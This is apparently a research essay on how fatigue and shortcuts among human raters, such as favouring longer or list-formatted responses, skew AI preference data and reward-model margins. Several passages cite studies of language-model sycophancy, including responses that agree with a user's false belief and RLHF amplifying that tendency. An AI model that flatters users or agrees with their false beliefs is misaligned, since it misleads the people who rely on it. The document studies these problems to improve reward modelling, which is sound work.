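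In the same study, a few workers ended up writing the same kinds of sentence for almost every image. The sentences were true, so they passed the accuracy check, but they were too general to give much information about the picture. Hata and colleagues classed about 7% of the people writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions as satisficers, using a cut-off based on how varied each person's phrases were. Phrasing also became slightly less varied among workers in general, with the share of two-word phrases that a worker didn't reuse falling from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. I would expect this combination of constant accuracy, faster work and less variety if people became slightly more rule-bound, but practice at a repetitive job would produce the same pattern.

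These workers could also stop whenever they liked, including when they felt tired, and anyone who disliked the work never reached 100 tasks. An employee with a quota and a timer, like the contractors in the first section, doesn't have that freedom. Hata and colleagues contrast their workers with US Air Force personnel on long mandatory shifts, whose cognitive performance kept getting worse.

Survey researchers have studied whether respondents put in less effort over the years, with unclear results. Di, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Determining Survey Satisficing of Online Longitudinal Survey Data*, followed 2,138 men in a long-running American HIV study who answered roughly 200 questions every six months. They grouped the men by how their answering speed changed over nine surveys, and classed the 543 (25%) who sped up in the later surveys as satisficers.

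The count of 543 satisficers is probably too high. All of them came from the slowest group, who got through about two words a second, while men who answered at six words a second didn't count as satisficers because their speed was falling. Most of the 543 (508 men) sped up only after the seventh survey, when the researchers also introduced a version with about 30 fewer questions. Only 35 men, or 1.6% of the sample, sped up steeply throughout. Some of the others may have sped up because they got used to the questions.

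There is also little sign that low effort belongs to a particular kind of person. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* analyzed ten surveys of the same Dutch panel and compared age and education groups on eight habits, including straightlining and agreeing with every statement. No group showed any habit consistently across all or almost all of the surveys, and many showed more of a habit in one survey and less in another. The analysis didn't track individuals, so a person could still have a stable habit. But the results suggest that who answers with little effort depends a lot on the questions.

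### Experiments on long series of choices

Annotation projects rarely have a control group, and item difficulty can change along the way. Choice experiments avoid part of the problem by randomly varying the options. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles made up of several features, and the researcher estimates how much each feature affects the choice. This is a good test of the two predictions because every feature should lose influence if people become noisier, while one or two easy features should gain influence at the expense of the rest if people become rule-bound.

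Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2018), in *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, asked people to choose between two hypothetical candidates for US president 30 times in a row. The sample was 4,921 people from Mechanical Turk, each paid $1.25, and 1,613 from a commercial survey panel. The candidates varied at random in education, party and two to 18 other features, including favourite sport and car.

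On the first choice among the Mechanical Turk participants, education changed a candidate's chance of being picked by 18.6 percentage points and party changed it by 26.3 points. On the second choice the effects were 15.2 and 23.8 points. They barely changed after that, and were 14.0 and 23.3 points on the thirtieth. Together, the two features explained 10.4% of the variation in choices at first, 7.9% on the second choice and 7.5% on the last. Results from the commercial panel were similar.

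Almost all of the drop came between the first and second choices, which is too early for fatigue. After that, people did not become noticeably noisier or more dependent on party, the feature a tired voter could most easily use as a shortcut. The averages could hide large shifts in opposite directions, but only if those shifts cancelled out almost exactly.

This experiment is the closest of these to what a rater does, since people compared two options and picked one. But choosing between short tables 30 times is not much work. A rater who reads two 500-word responses and checks facts will spend longer on a few pairs than these participants spent on the whole survey. Bansak and colleagues say that fatigue could set in earlier when the choices are more complex, and that their participants were experienced survey takers.

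In *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, Swait and Adamowicz (1997) found that grocery shoppers shifted towards simpler rules after only 16 choices. The 280 shoppers chose among frozen orange juice concentrates that differed in brand, grade, sweetness, package size and price, and sometimes had the option to buy nothing. The researchers measured each choice's difficulty by how evenly matched the options were, and added this up over the series to estimate how much mental work each shopper had already done.

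They then fitted a model in which shoppers move between hidden states as the work accumulates, with each state giving the features different weights. Three states fitted the 3,942 choices best. Early on, shoppers were more likely to be in a state where they considered several features of each brand and strongly disliked generic juice. As the work accumulated, they became more likely to be in a state where they relied mainly on brand and sweetness. This matches the rule-bound prediction. The published version, *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice* (2001), also claims that preferences change as the task goes on.

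The study has two limitations. First, nobody observed how the shoppers decided, so the states are inferred from a model, and that model assumes the same level of noise in every state. If tired shoppers had simply become more erratic, the model would have shown this as a change in their tastes. But noise alone would shrink all the weights in proportion, and the relative sizes of the weights differ across the three states, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation. Second, every shopper had done about the same amount of mental work by any given point in the series, so the study can't separate fatigue from practice. A shopper who has learned which brand she likes has good reason to stop reading the rest of the label, even if she isn't tired.

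The same two researchers had earlier analysed choices about several products, including juice, campgrounds and loans, with a model that let the noise vary. They found that difficult choices increased the noise but did not change the weights. Their two studies therefore support opposite predictions, partly because of the assumptions built into each model. *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* allows for both effects and finds that difficulty and decision time affect both the amount of error and the way people decide.

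*Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne, 2018) reports three experiments in which people made choices with and without a demanding memory task to do at the same time. The choices involved gambles, earlier or later payments, and games against another player. In all three experiments, the extra load mainly made people less consistent and had much less effect on what they preferred. This is the best support for the noise prediction. However, being distracted isn't the same as having rated for six hours, and a pair of gambles offers far fewer surface cues to fall back on than a pair of AI responses.

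Sleepiness gave a different result. In *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences* (2017), Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie randomly assigned people to sessions at a time of day that suited their body clock or one that didn't. People at the wrong time of day took more risk when they divided money between two risky investments, but they were about as consistent as the others. A developer screening for sleepy raters by consistency would have missed them.

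### Decision fatigue at work

*Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts* (2019), by the economist David Hirshleifer and three colleagues, provides field evidence from stock analysts, who often forecast the earnings of several companies on the same day. The more forecasts an analyst had already issued that day, the less accurate the next one was. Analysts also became more likely to stay near the consensus of other analysts, reissue their own earlier forecast, or give a round number.

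Each of these easy rules makes the analyst look steadier. Repeating last month's number keeps his forecasts the same over time, and copying the consensus brings them closer to other analysts' forecasts. If raters behave the same way, fatigue would make them more consistent with themselves and with each other while the quality of their ratings fell. But fatigue may not explain the analysts' behavior, because they choose the order in which they work and could be leaving the companies that deserve less thought until last.

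*No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare* (2025) examined nurses' judgements on a national telephone advice line in Sweden, where shift patterns made the level of fatigue close to random for part of the data. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would fall back on their own usual judgement and rate cases as more urgent. Neither happened, and the statistical tests favoured no effect over the predicted one. I give this more weight than the analysts' forecasts because the researchers set out to test for a retreat to personal habits and the nurses had less control over which case came next. It doesn't rule out an effect of fatigue in duller work with lower stakes, and rating chatbot answers may well be duller than talking to patients.

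### Strain from distressing material

Fatigue isn't the only state that might change a rater's choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and put off practical advice. These raters would have a real but temporary preference that shifted their choices in one direction, without being noisier or lazier.

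Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers, who see violent and abusive material, rather than from people who compare AI responses. The same companies sometimes employ people for both kinds of work, but public sources don't show how many raters move from one kind to the other. Raters could also see distressing prompts, such as those about self-harm, during ordinary comparisons.

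If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validating responses should grow with the amount of distressing content she has seen. A developer could check this using records of what each rater saw and when, which outsiders don't have. The hypothesis would be weaker if raters' choices stayed stable over time after controlling for prompt topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

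### Breaks and shorter sessions

Breaks seem to help people do more work. *Will Break for Productivity* (2017) cites earlier research in which workers felt refreshed after breaks and got more done than those who took none. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes an experiment in which occasional breaks to play a game or read a comic may have kept workers on the job for longer. Neither result shows that raters go back to weighing the content of the responses after a break, so a developer could end up with more labels of the same quality.

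People are also poor judges of how much rest they need. Hata and colleagues cite a study in which people who worked continuously and then chose their own breaks did not fully recover and performed worse afterwards.

Simulations can't settle the question either. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) built a system that assigns each item to an annotator according to past accuracy, mood and tiredness. It made fewer errors than a system that ignored mood and tiredness. But the annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that tiredness made their performance worse, by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another. The result shows that such a system can exploit an effect of tiredness if one exists, but not how large the effect is in people, or whether tired people make scattered errors or all lean the same way.

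Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within a set window of time, and that managers watch for lengthening runs of identical labels. Both take little effort, but the Setswana project used neither. Its annotators agreed least on their last batch, which they spread over a month with long gaps between short bursts of work. This suggests that more time between sessions isn't always better.

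None of these studies randomly assigned raters to short or long sessions and compared how they chose. The most relevant evidence on getting people to read properly is Miura and Kobayashi's finding that a repeated attention check corrected shallow reading, but they tested a warning rather than a break. If Hata and colleagues are right that people settle on a way of working in their first few tasks, a rater who starts with a shortcut will probably keep using it after a break.

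## Which shortcuts show up when people rate AI responses?

Researchers usually infer shortcuts from raters' choices and rarely watch raters at work. They measure a feature of each response, such as its length, and check whether people favour responses that have more of it. This works best when the responses answer the same prompt, because then the prompt can't explain the difference in ratings.

The features that come up most often are length, lists and headings, a confident tone, agreement with the rater, and position on the screen. Raters can notice any of these more easily than they can check whether a response is right. The evidence from human raters is strongest for length.

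### Length

Length saves the most effort, since a rater can judge it at a glance.

The most detailed evidence comes from PRISM, the public dataset in which one rater gave the same greeting three very different scores. Its participants were crowdworkers recruited in late 2023. They first said how important seven qualities, such as being factual or helpful, were to them in an AI's responses. Each then had up to seven conversations with AI models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's prompt, and the participant scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The underlying 1–100 scores were hidden.

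Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these first responses, which came from 21 models and were rated by 1,396 people. They measured twelve features of each text and estimated how strongly each feature was associated with higher ratings among responses to the same prompt, holding the other features constant. They also allowed for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen.

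Length had the strongest association with ratings of the twelve. A one-standard-deviation increase in length went with 5.56 more rating points (standard error 0.31), compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt. Length was not among the qualities in the PRISM survey, so a developer who relied on what participants said they valued would have missed it.

The text features are moderately associated with ratings. In a typical conversation, the highest-rated and lowest-rated responses were 52 points apart. Model identity and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve text features raised this to 25.6%. If most participants had ranked responses only by length, the text features would have explained far more.

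After the first turn, participants continued with the model they had rated highest and scored two of its responses at each later turn. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on these pairs, where a difference in length can't come from one model being better than another. The table shows how many points the rating changes for each standard deviation of a feature.

| Feature of the response | Different models, first turn | Two samples from one model |
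|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 1.84 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | 1.12 |
| Coherence (no cut-off endings or repetition) | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | −0.81 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Phrases that mark several viewpoints | 0.65 | 0.01 |

The figures for length and relevance both fall by two thirds. Much of the drop probably comes from the two samples being alike and getting similar scores, so it isn't good evidence that length in particular was standing in for something else. The remaining effects are small. When Chen and colleagues used the first-turn results to predict which of two samples a participant would prefer, they were right in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

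#### Longer responses seem more factual

After each conversation, participants scored their chosen first response on the seven qualities from the survey. They tended to rate it as more "factual and informative" when it was longer than its rivals, and one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a 0.09 standard deviation increase in that score. The number of figures and names per 100 words, which Chen and colleagues used to measure factual content, had almost no association with that score (0.01).

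This could be a shortcut error, with people mistaking long responses for accurate ones. But the survey question combined "factual" with "informative", and longer responses often do contain more information. Nobody checked the responses for accuracy, so the data can't show whether participants were mistaken. They also gave these scores after choosing the response and talking to the model, so they may already have been inclined to think well of it.

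Participants also rated how much each quality had mattered in their choice. These ratings were strongly associated with the scores they gave the response for the same quality (a standardized association of 0.55), but barely associated with its measurable features (0.045 for length, and less after controlling for the scores). A person drawn to a long response would therefore tend to report, perhaps sincerely, that she chose it for being informative. This limits what developers can learn about shortcuts from the written reasons that some raters have to give.

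#### Some people care about length more than others

Participants differed in how much response length affected their ratings, and part of the difference was stable across their conversations. When Chen and colleagues put everyone's ratings on a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about 9% of participants gave length zero or negative weight, and another 9% gave it at least twice the average weight.

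The same person's weights also varied from one conversation to the next, by about as much as people varied from one another. Because participants had a median of only six conversations each, individual weights were almost impossible to estimate. Estimates from two random halves of a participant's conversations had a correlation of only 0.02. Chen and colleagues showed by simulation that this correlation would be close to zero even if the stable differences between people are real. However, their evidence for those differences depends on the model, and a simpler method could not confirm them. A company that collects a thousand judgements a week from each rater would have much more data for estimating individual weights.

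Some of the variation looks like taste. In comments after conversations, at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed responses at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the automatic search missed most of the requests that a human reader found. People who had asked for shorter responses in other conversations gave length less weight, even when Chen and colleagues counted only earlier conversations. Someone who picks long responses and also asks for them may simply want detail.

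The weight on length also depended on the request. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. A rater who mechanically picked the longest response wouldn't adjust to the question like this. People may want fuller answers to long or contested questions. But answers to these questions are also harder to judge, and Krosnick's theory predicts more satisficing on difficult tasks, so raters could still have been using length as a shortcut.

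#### Newer and longer responses

PRISM is old by AI standards, and its responses were unusually short. The researchers told the models to stay under 50 words, and the median response had 57. A participant could read all four responses in about a minute, so a shortcut would have saved little effort. The 50-word limit also cut out things a reader might want, and 12.9% of the responses stopped mid-sentence. Extra length was therefore more likely to be a real improvement in PRISM than it would be for raters comparing two 500-word responses.

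*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants in September 2025. By then, 32.3% of them used AI chatbots daily, up from 5.3% when they first took part. Each participant wrote a prompt, saw four models' responses to it and picked a favourite. Each additional 100 characters, or roughly 17 words, was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a response being picked. If two responses were otherwise equal, one that was 100 characters longer would be picked over the other 61% of the time.

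The preference for longer responses therefore persisted after two more years of experience with chatbots. However, these responses were short, averaging about 260 to 360 characters. Some of the apparent preference for length may also have been a preference for other qualities, since the researchers had given extra training on PRISM ratings to the two models that wrote the longest responses, and participants still preferred one of them after an adjustment for length.

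*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to label which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, and compared the labels with people's choices. Its measure runs from −1 to 1, and half the score added to 50% is roughly how often someone who chose by that trait alone would match the human choices. In MultiPref, a dataset with judgements from both experts and non-experts, verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 for the two experts and 0.37 for both non-experts. Someone who always picked the more verbose response would therefore match the experts about 65% of the time and the non-experts nearly 69%.

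The expert figure is close to the 65% assumed for the careful rater in the first section, so a rater who went by length alone wouldn't stand out among these annotators. The gap between experts and non-experts fits Krosnick's claim that people with less ability satisfice more, but it is small, and the experts favoured verbose responses too. GPT-4-Turbo, an AI model that judged the same pairs, favoured them most strongly (0.38), which fatigue can't explain.

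Verbosity scored only 0.16 on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous models. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that length alone had only a weak effect in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The preference for longer responses may also vary by language, since the Hindi-speaking annotators for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, favoured them especially often.

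#### When the extra length is padding

All of these findings are correlations, and a long response can differ from a short one in many ways besides length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had an AI model rewrite responses to increase one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They made 100 such pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To lengthen a response, for instance, the model might pad it with redundant phrases. Three people judged each pair.

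Averaged over the five features, the correlation between the added feature and people's choices was −0.12, so people slightly disfavored these features when they added no substance. This suggests that the preference for longer responses in ordinary data comes either from what the extra words contain or from raters who read less carefully than those in this experiment.

These raters had good reason to read carefully. For four of the five features, each person could judge at most three pairs per study, had already passed a test for AI rating tasks, had to explain each choice in writing, and was warned that careless submissions would be rejected. The result is good evidence of what attentive people prefer, but weak evidence of how someone would choose six hours into a shift.

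### Lists and headings

A response with bullet points looks organized before anyone reads it, so a hurried rater can take the layout as a sign that the writer covered the subject properly. Layout also legitimately saves effort by helping careful readers find things.

In the PRISM reanalysis, participants rated responses 1.93 points higher for each additional standard deviation of lists, headings and bold lines, about a third of the increase associated with length. They also rated responses with more of this formatting as more helpful (by 0.07 standard deviations) and more creative (by 0.06). These differences may be small because a 57-word response has little room for headings.

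Elsewhere, formatting matters about as much as length. In the Chatbot Arena data that Findeis and colleagues analysed, it was the trait most closely linked to winning votes, at 0.17, just ahead of verbosity. In MultiPref it scored between 0.22 and 0.26 with all four groups of human annotators. In 2,500 examples that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined from a large collection of comparisons used to train reward models, people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none.

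Formatting was also the clear exception in the rewriting experiment. People and reward models both strongly favoured the version with a list, to about the same degree. Since the two versions were meant to have the same content, the list itself probably caused the preference. This is the best causal evidence for any of the five cues. But these raters were attentive, which suggests that people really like lists or benefit from them, at least for short factual questions like those tested. An inattentive rater who always picked the response with a list would often agree with them, which makes the shortcut hard to spot.

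### Confident tone

To judge whether a claim is true, a rater needs to know the subject or look it up. A rater can avoid both by taking a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. This is in principle the most worrying of the cues, because a wrong response can sound as confident as a correct one.

The best-known evidence is *Human feedback is not gold standard* (2024), in which Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. This is a stronger claim than that people like confidence, because it means confidence hides errors from them. The models in the study are now several generations old, and more recent studies have mostly tested the simpler question of whether people prefer confident responses.

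Raters slightly favour responses that sound confident. In the Chatbot Arena data, making more confident statements scored 0.10 on the measure that Findeis and colleagues use, below verbosity and formatting and about level with giving more examples. Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. Confident responses may also be more accurate. An AI model labelled the traits, and voters had a similar preference (0.11) for responses it labelled factually correct.

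Kirk and colleagues had an AI model score the responses in *PRISM-X* on a ten-point scale for how firmly they took a position, as opposed to hedging. Firmness made no difference to people's ratings after allowing for length and three other traits. It had a small effect on which model people ranked first, with each extra point raising the odds by 7%.

In the original PRISM data, refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI language model" lowered a response's score by about two points per standard deviation. Cautious phrases, such as advice to see a doctor, had almost no effect (0.05 points). So participants disliked being refused an answer but didn't seem to mind warnings attached to one. Because a confident tone is easy to confuse with a lack of refusals, some of the apparent preference for confidence may be a dislike of responses that avoid the question.

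In the newer figures, confidence only weakly predicts what people choose. It may still lead people to overlook errors, but none of these later comparisons measured what share of the errors in the responses the raters missed.

### Agreement with the rater

A rater has nothing to look up and no reason to reconsider when a response agrees with what she already believes, but one that contradicts her takes more work to judge because she has to decide who is right.

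*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged which response in each pair had more of each of 24 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature influenced people's choices with the others held equal. People tended to prefer responses that agreed with the user. The size of this effect is uncertain because the analysis measured explicit and implicit agreement separately and couldn't distinguish their contributions well.

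*PRISM-X*, a newer study, found that ratings were 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each additional point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. The estimate controls for length, which matters because more sycophantic responses were also longer. Specific, tailored content was associated with an increase about twice as large, 4.88 points.

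Other results are less clear. In the rewriting experiment, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, as they would if flattery made no difference. In the original PRISM data, phrases such as "great question" and "you are right" added a negligible 0.09 points.

These results may be compatible. Counting stock phrases detects open praise, while the AI model that scored *PRISM-X* could also detect responses that quietly avoid disagreeing. People may discount the praise but enjoy the lack of disagreement. The raters also differed in whether the opinions were their own. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, many of them about their values or a controversial topic, so an agreeable response agreed with their own views. For the flattery test, Bharadwaj and colleagues generated prompts expressing opinions in which the raters had no stake, such as the view that modern art is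 lazy compared with classical techniques.

Professional raters, such as the contractors who read ChatGPT users' prompts, often judge other people's conversations. Agreement with the user would work as a shortcut for them mainly when they shared the user's opinion. Agreement is also harder to see than length, because the rater has to read enough of each response to find out what it claims, so a rater trying to minimize effort would probably use a different cue.

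### Position on the screen

A rater can pick the same position every time without reading the responses. A milder shortcut, also seen in surveys, is to settle for the first acceptable option.

*PRISM-X* participants, who ranked four models side by side, ranked the model in the last position highest 28.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They ranked the model in each of the other three positions highest 23.2% to 24.1% of the time. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who read from left to right may pay more attention to one side of a layout.

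*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison of human and AI evaluators, tested the effect of position more directly by repeating 10% of the pairs with the responses swapped. Human raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average and showed no particular preference for option A or B.

A rater who always picked the same side would score 0% on this test, because every verdict would reverse when the responses swapped places. One who tossed a coin would score 50%. An average above 90% means that, ignoring ties, fewer than a tenth of the verdicts could have come from picking a side and fewer than a fifth from tossing a coin. As with shuffling, swapping the responses doesn't affect a rater who goes by length. Position has only a weak influence on verdicts in the human data.

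### Shortcut, sign of quality or taste

A feature can predict ratings without being a shortcut. Three raters might each prefer the longer of two responses in 70% of pairs, but for different reasons. Anna reads neither response and usually just picks the longer one. Ben reads both and finds that the longer one usually answers more of the question. Carla reads both and finds them equally good, but she likes detail. A regression of ratings on length would give the same result for all three, although only Anna's choices are spuriously consistent.

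The evidence on length contains signs of all three. The people who asked for shorter answers and then gave length less weight resemble Carla, and people who wanted fuller answers to longer prompts resemble Ben. The link between a response's length and how factual it seems would fit Anna, but also Ben if the longer responses really were more informative. We could learn more by changing the responses so that the longer one becomes the shorter and asking the same people again, as *JudgmentBench* (2026) did.

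None of these studies measured how carefully people read. *PRISM-X* has a measure labelled "attention", but it records which of the four models a participant wrote to first. That choice matched the person's stated favourite less than 40% of the time, so it may show what drew someone's attention but not whether they considered the content. In the rewriting experiment, the researchers tried to make everyone attentive, so there was no careless group to compare. The PRISM reanalysis had no direct record of effort, and its participants were crowdworkers in short sessions who judged answers to their own questions.

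A direct test would check whether response length or formatting influences the same raters' choices more when they are inattentive than when they are attentive.

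## How does a shortcut become a large reward margin?

Without such a test, nobody can say what share of the judgements in a real dataset follow a shortcut. But we can calculate how any given share would affect a reward model, because the Bradley–Terry model converts every choice rate into a reward margin.

Suppose attentive raters choose the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, the Bradley–Terry formula for a reward margin of $d$. A reward model trained only on their choices would learn $d$, so we can treat it as the true margin. Now suppose a share $s$ of the judgements are inattentive. The reward model is trained on only the pooled choices, so it doesn't matter whether 30% of the raters are always inattentive or every rater is inattentive 30% of the time.

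### Inattentive raters who choose at random

If the inattentive raters toss a coin, half of their judgements go to the better response. The pooled choice rate is

$$P = (1-s)\,\sigma(d) + \frac{s}{2}$$

With a true margin of $d = 1$, attentive raters choose the better response 73% of the time. If 30% of judgements are coin tosses, the overall rate $P$ falls to 66% and the fitted margin, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, falls to 0.67. Random choices do not reverse the preference, because $P$ stays above one half whenever $d$ is above 0, but they limit the fitted margin. Even if every attentive rater picked the better response, 15% of all choices would go to the worse one, and the fitted margin could not exceed 1.73.

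Reward modelling allowed for random lapses early on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answered uniformly at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward is. This assumption matters most on easy pairs. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, one wrong choice on a pair with a margin of 8 adds 8 to the training loss. With the 10% assumption it adds about 3, so a few slips do less to shrink the large margins.

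When the assumed lapse rate matches the real one, the correction recovers the true margin. In the example above, a model that allows for 30% random answers would recover the true margin of 1 from the 66% choice rate. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) also models lapses as errors, separating them from real differences in how people interpret a rating task. It assumes that error rates are the same for all raters.

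### Inattentive raters who take the longer response

Suppose instead that the inattentive raters always take the longer response. Their effect now depends on which response is better:

$$P = (1-s)\,\sigma(d) + s \quad \text{if the better response is longer}$$

$$P = (1-s)\,\sigma(d) \quad \text{if the better response is shorter}$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $d = 1$ again, raters choose the better response 81% of the time if it is longer, and the fitted margin is 1.46. If it is shorter, they choose it 51% of the time and the margin is 0.05. The attentive raters' opinion is equally strong in both cases, but the reward model learns a clear preference in the first and almost none in the second.

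The shortcut raises the reward margin by 0.46 when the better response is longer, but lowers it by 0.95 when the better response is shorter. In the first case, 73% of the shortcut judgements would have gone to the better response anyway, so the shortcut changes only the other 27%. In the second case, it reverses the 73% that would have gone to the better response.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive the general form of this calculation for their hypothesis about strained raters. If a share $f$ of judgements comes from raters whose chance of choosing a response has moved by $\delta$, the pooled choice rate moves by $f\delta$. In their example, 20% of judgements come from raters whose chance has moved by 15 percentage points, which shifts the pooled rate from 50% to 53% and the margin from 0 to 0.12. When two responses are equally good, an all-or-nothing shortcut moves a rater's chance of choosing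 the longer one from 50% to 100%, so the same 20% of judgements would shift the pooled rate to 60% and the margin to 0.41.

Their derivation also shows that raters who independently lean the same way produce the same average shift as raters who share an office and a supervisor. Similar working conditions only make the estimate less precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters who make one judgement each and work in groups of 200. If judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 judgements contain about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among raters of AI responses, so the figures are only illustrative.

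### The bonus for length alone

When two responses are equally good, attentive raters split evenly and the shortcut decides the result. The longer response wins with probability $(1-s)/2 + s$, or $(1+s)/2$, and its margin is

$$\ln\frac{1+s}{1-s}$$

At $s = 0.3$, this length bonus is 0.62. With 1,000 independent judgements of such pairs, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.07. If the judgements carried only as much information as 48 independent ones, it would be off by about 0.30, and a developer could easily mistake the bonus for chance. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the bonus.

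A share of 0.3 corresponds to raters choosing the longer response 65% of the time, which is about how often a rule of "take the more verbose response" would match the expert annotators in MultiPref. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) found a stronger preference when one MultiPref response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer response then won with log-odds of 0.99, or 73% of the time. If the responses were equally good and shortcuts explained the whole preference, raters would have to follow the shortcut in 46% of judgements. That share is implausibly high for paid annotators whose work someone checks, so quality and taste probably explain part of the preference.

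We can't tell from the choices alone how much of the 0.99 comes from each cause, and Ferrara and colleagues prove why. They give each rater a number for how strongly that person favours a feature such as length, and add it to the reward. If every rater's number goes down by 1 while the reward for length goes up by 1, the probability of every choice stays the same. If raters have judged enough of the same pairs, we can therefore work out how much more one rater favours length than another, but not how much of the preference that everyone shares is bias. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also cites a result that comparisons of two responses cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more are necessary.

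A developer who assumes that all inattention is random can make the error worse. Suppose 30% of judgements follow the length shortcut, and the developer corrects for 30% random answers. Between equally good responses, the length bonus rises from 0.62 to 0.92. If the better response is longer, the margin rises from 1.46 to 2.85, almost three times its true value of 1. The correction removes inattentive choices equally from both responses, although all of them went to the longer one, so half of them are still counted as attentive raters' preferences.

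### How much worse can the longer response be?

A longer response can be worse and still tie. This happens when the shorter response wins exactly half of the choices, so that $(1-s)\,\sigma(d) = 1/2$. Solving for $d$ gives the break-even point:

$$d = -\ln(1-2s)$$

At $s = 0.3$ the break-even point is 0.92. If the longer response is worse by that amount, attentive raters would reject it 71% of the time, but the reward model would score the two responses equally. If it is worse by less than 0.92, the reward model scores it higher.

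The table gives the results for shares from 0.1 to 0.4. The first three columns of margins assume a true margin of 1.

| Share of inattentive judgements | Margin if the better response is longer | Margin if the better response is shorter | Margin if the inattentive choose at random | Length bonus at equal quality | Break-even point | Attentive raters who reject the longer response at break-even |
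|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 1.65 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.61 | 83% |

When raters use the shortcut for only a small share of judgements, the break-even point is close to the length bonus, but the break-even point grows much faster as that share rises. When they use it for 40% of judgements, the reward model scores the longer response higher even though 73% of attentive raters prefer the shorter one.

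At $s = 0.5$ the break-even point becomes infinite, because half of all choices go to the longer response whatever it contains. The shorter one can at best tie, and only if every attentive rater picks it. Above one half, the longer response always wins. The shortcut damages serious cases well before that, because it limits the margin in favour of a shorter response to at most $\ln\frac{1-s}{s}$, which is 0.85 at $s = 0.3$.

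If the user asks about two medicines and the longer response gives a dangerous answer, attentive raters choose the shorter response 99% of the time, which is a true margin of 4.6. When 30% of judgements follow the shortcut, the fitted margin falls to 0.81. If the dangerous answer is in the shorter response instead, with the same 30% following the shortcut, the fitted margin in favour of the longer one is 5.0. The reward model would learn to penalize the same mistake about six times as heavily when it appears in the shorter response.

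This ceiling affects how a bias spreads across many pairs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study pairs in which one response agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. They measure bias as the average log-odds in favour of agreeing, and show that under ideal conditions, agreeing gets the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. Either kind of response can win most of the pairs and still get the lower average reward, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

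The same reasoning applies to length. Suppose attentive raters choose the longer response 60% of the time in nine pairs, and 1% of the time in a tenth pair where the longer response is dangerous. The average log-odds are −0.09, so the single heavy loss keeps longer responses from getting a higher average reward. If raters use the shortcut of choosing the longer response in 30% of judgements, the rates become 72% and 31%. The average rises to 0.77 because the shortcut widens the nine narrow wins and greatly reduces the one heavy loss.

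### Fitting one rater at a time

So far, we have pooled all the choices. Estimating each rater's preferences separately, as some methods do, makes the effect of a shortcut much larger and easier to see.

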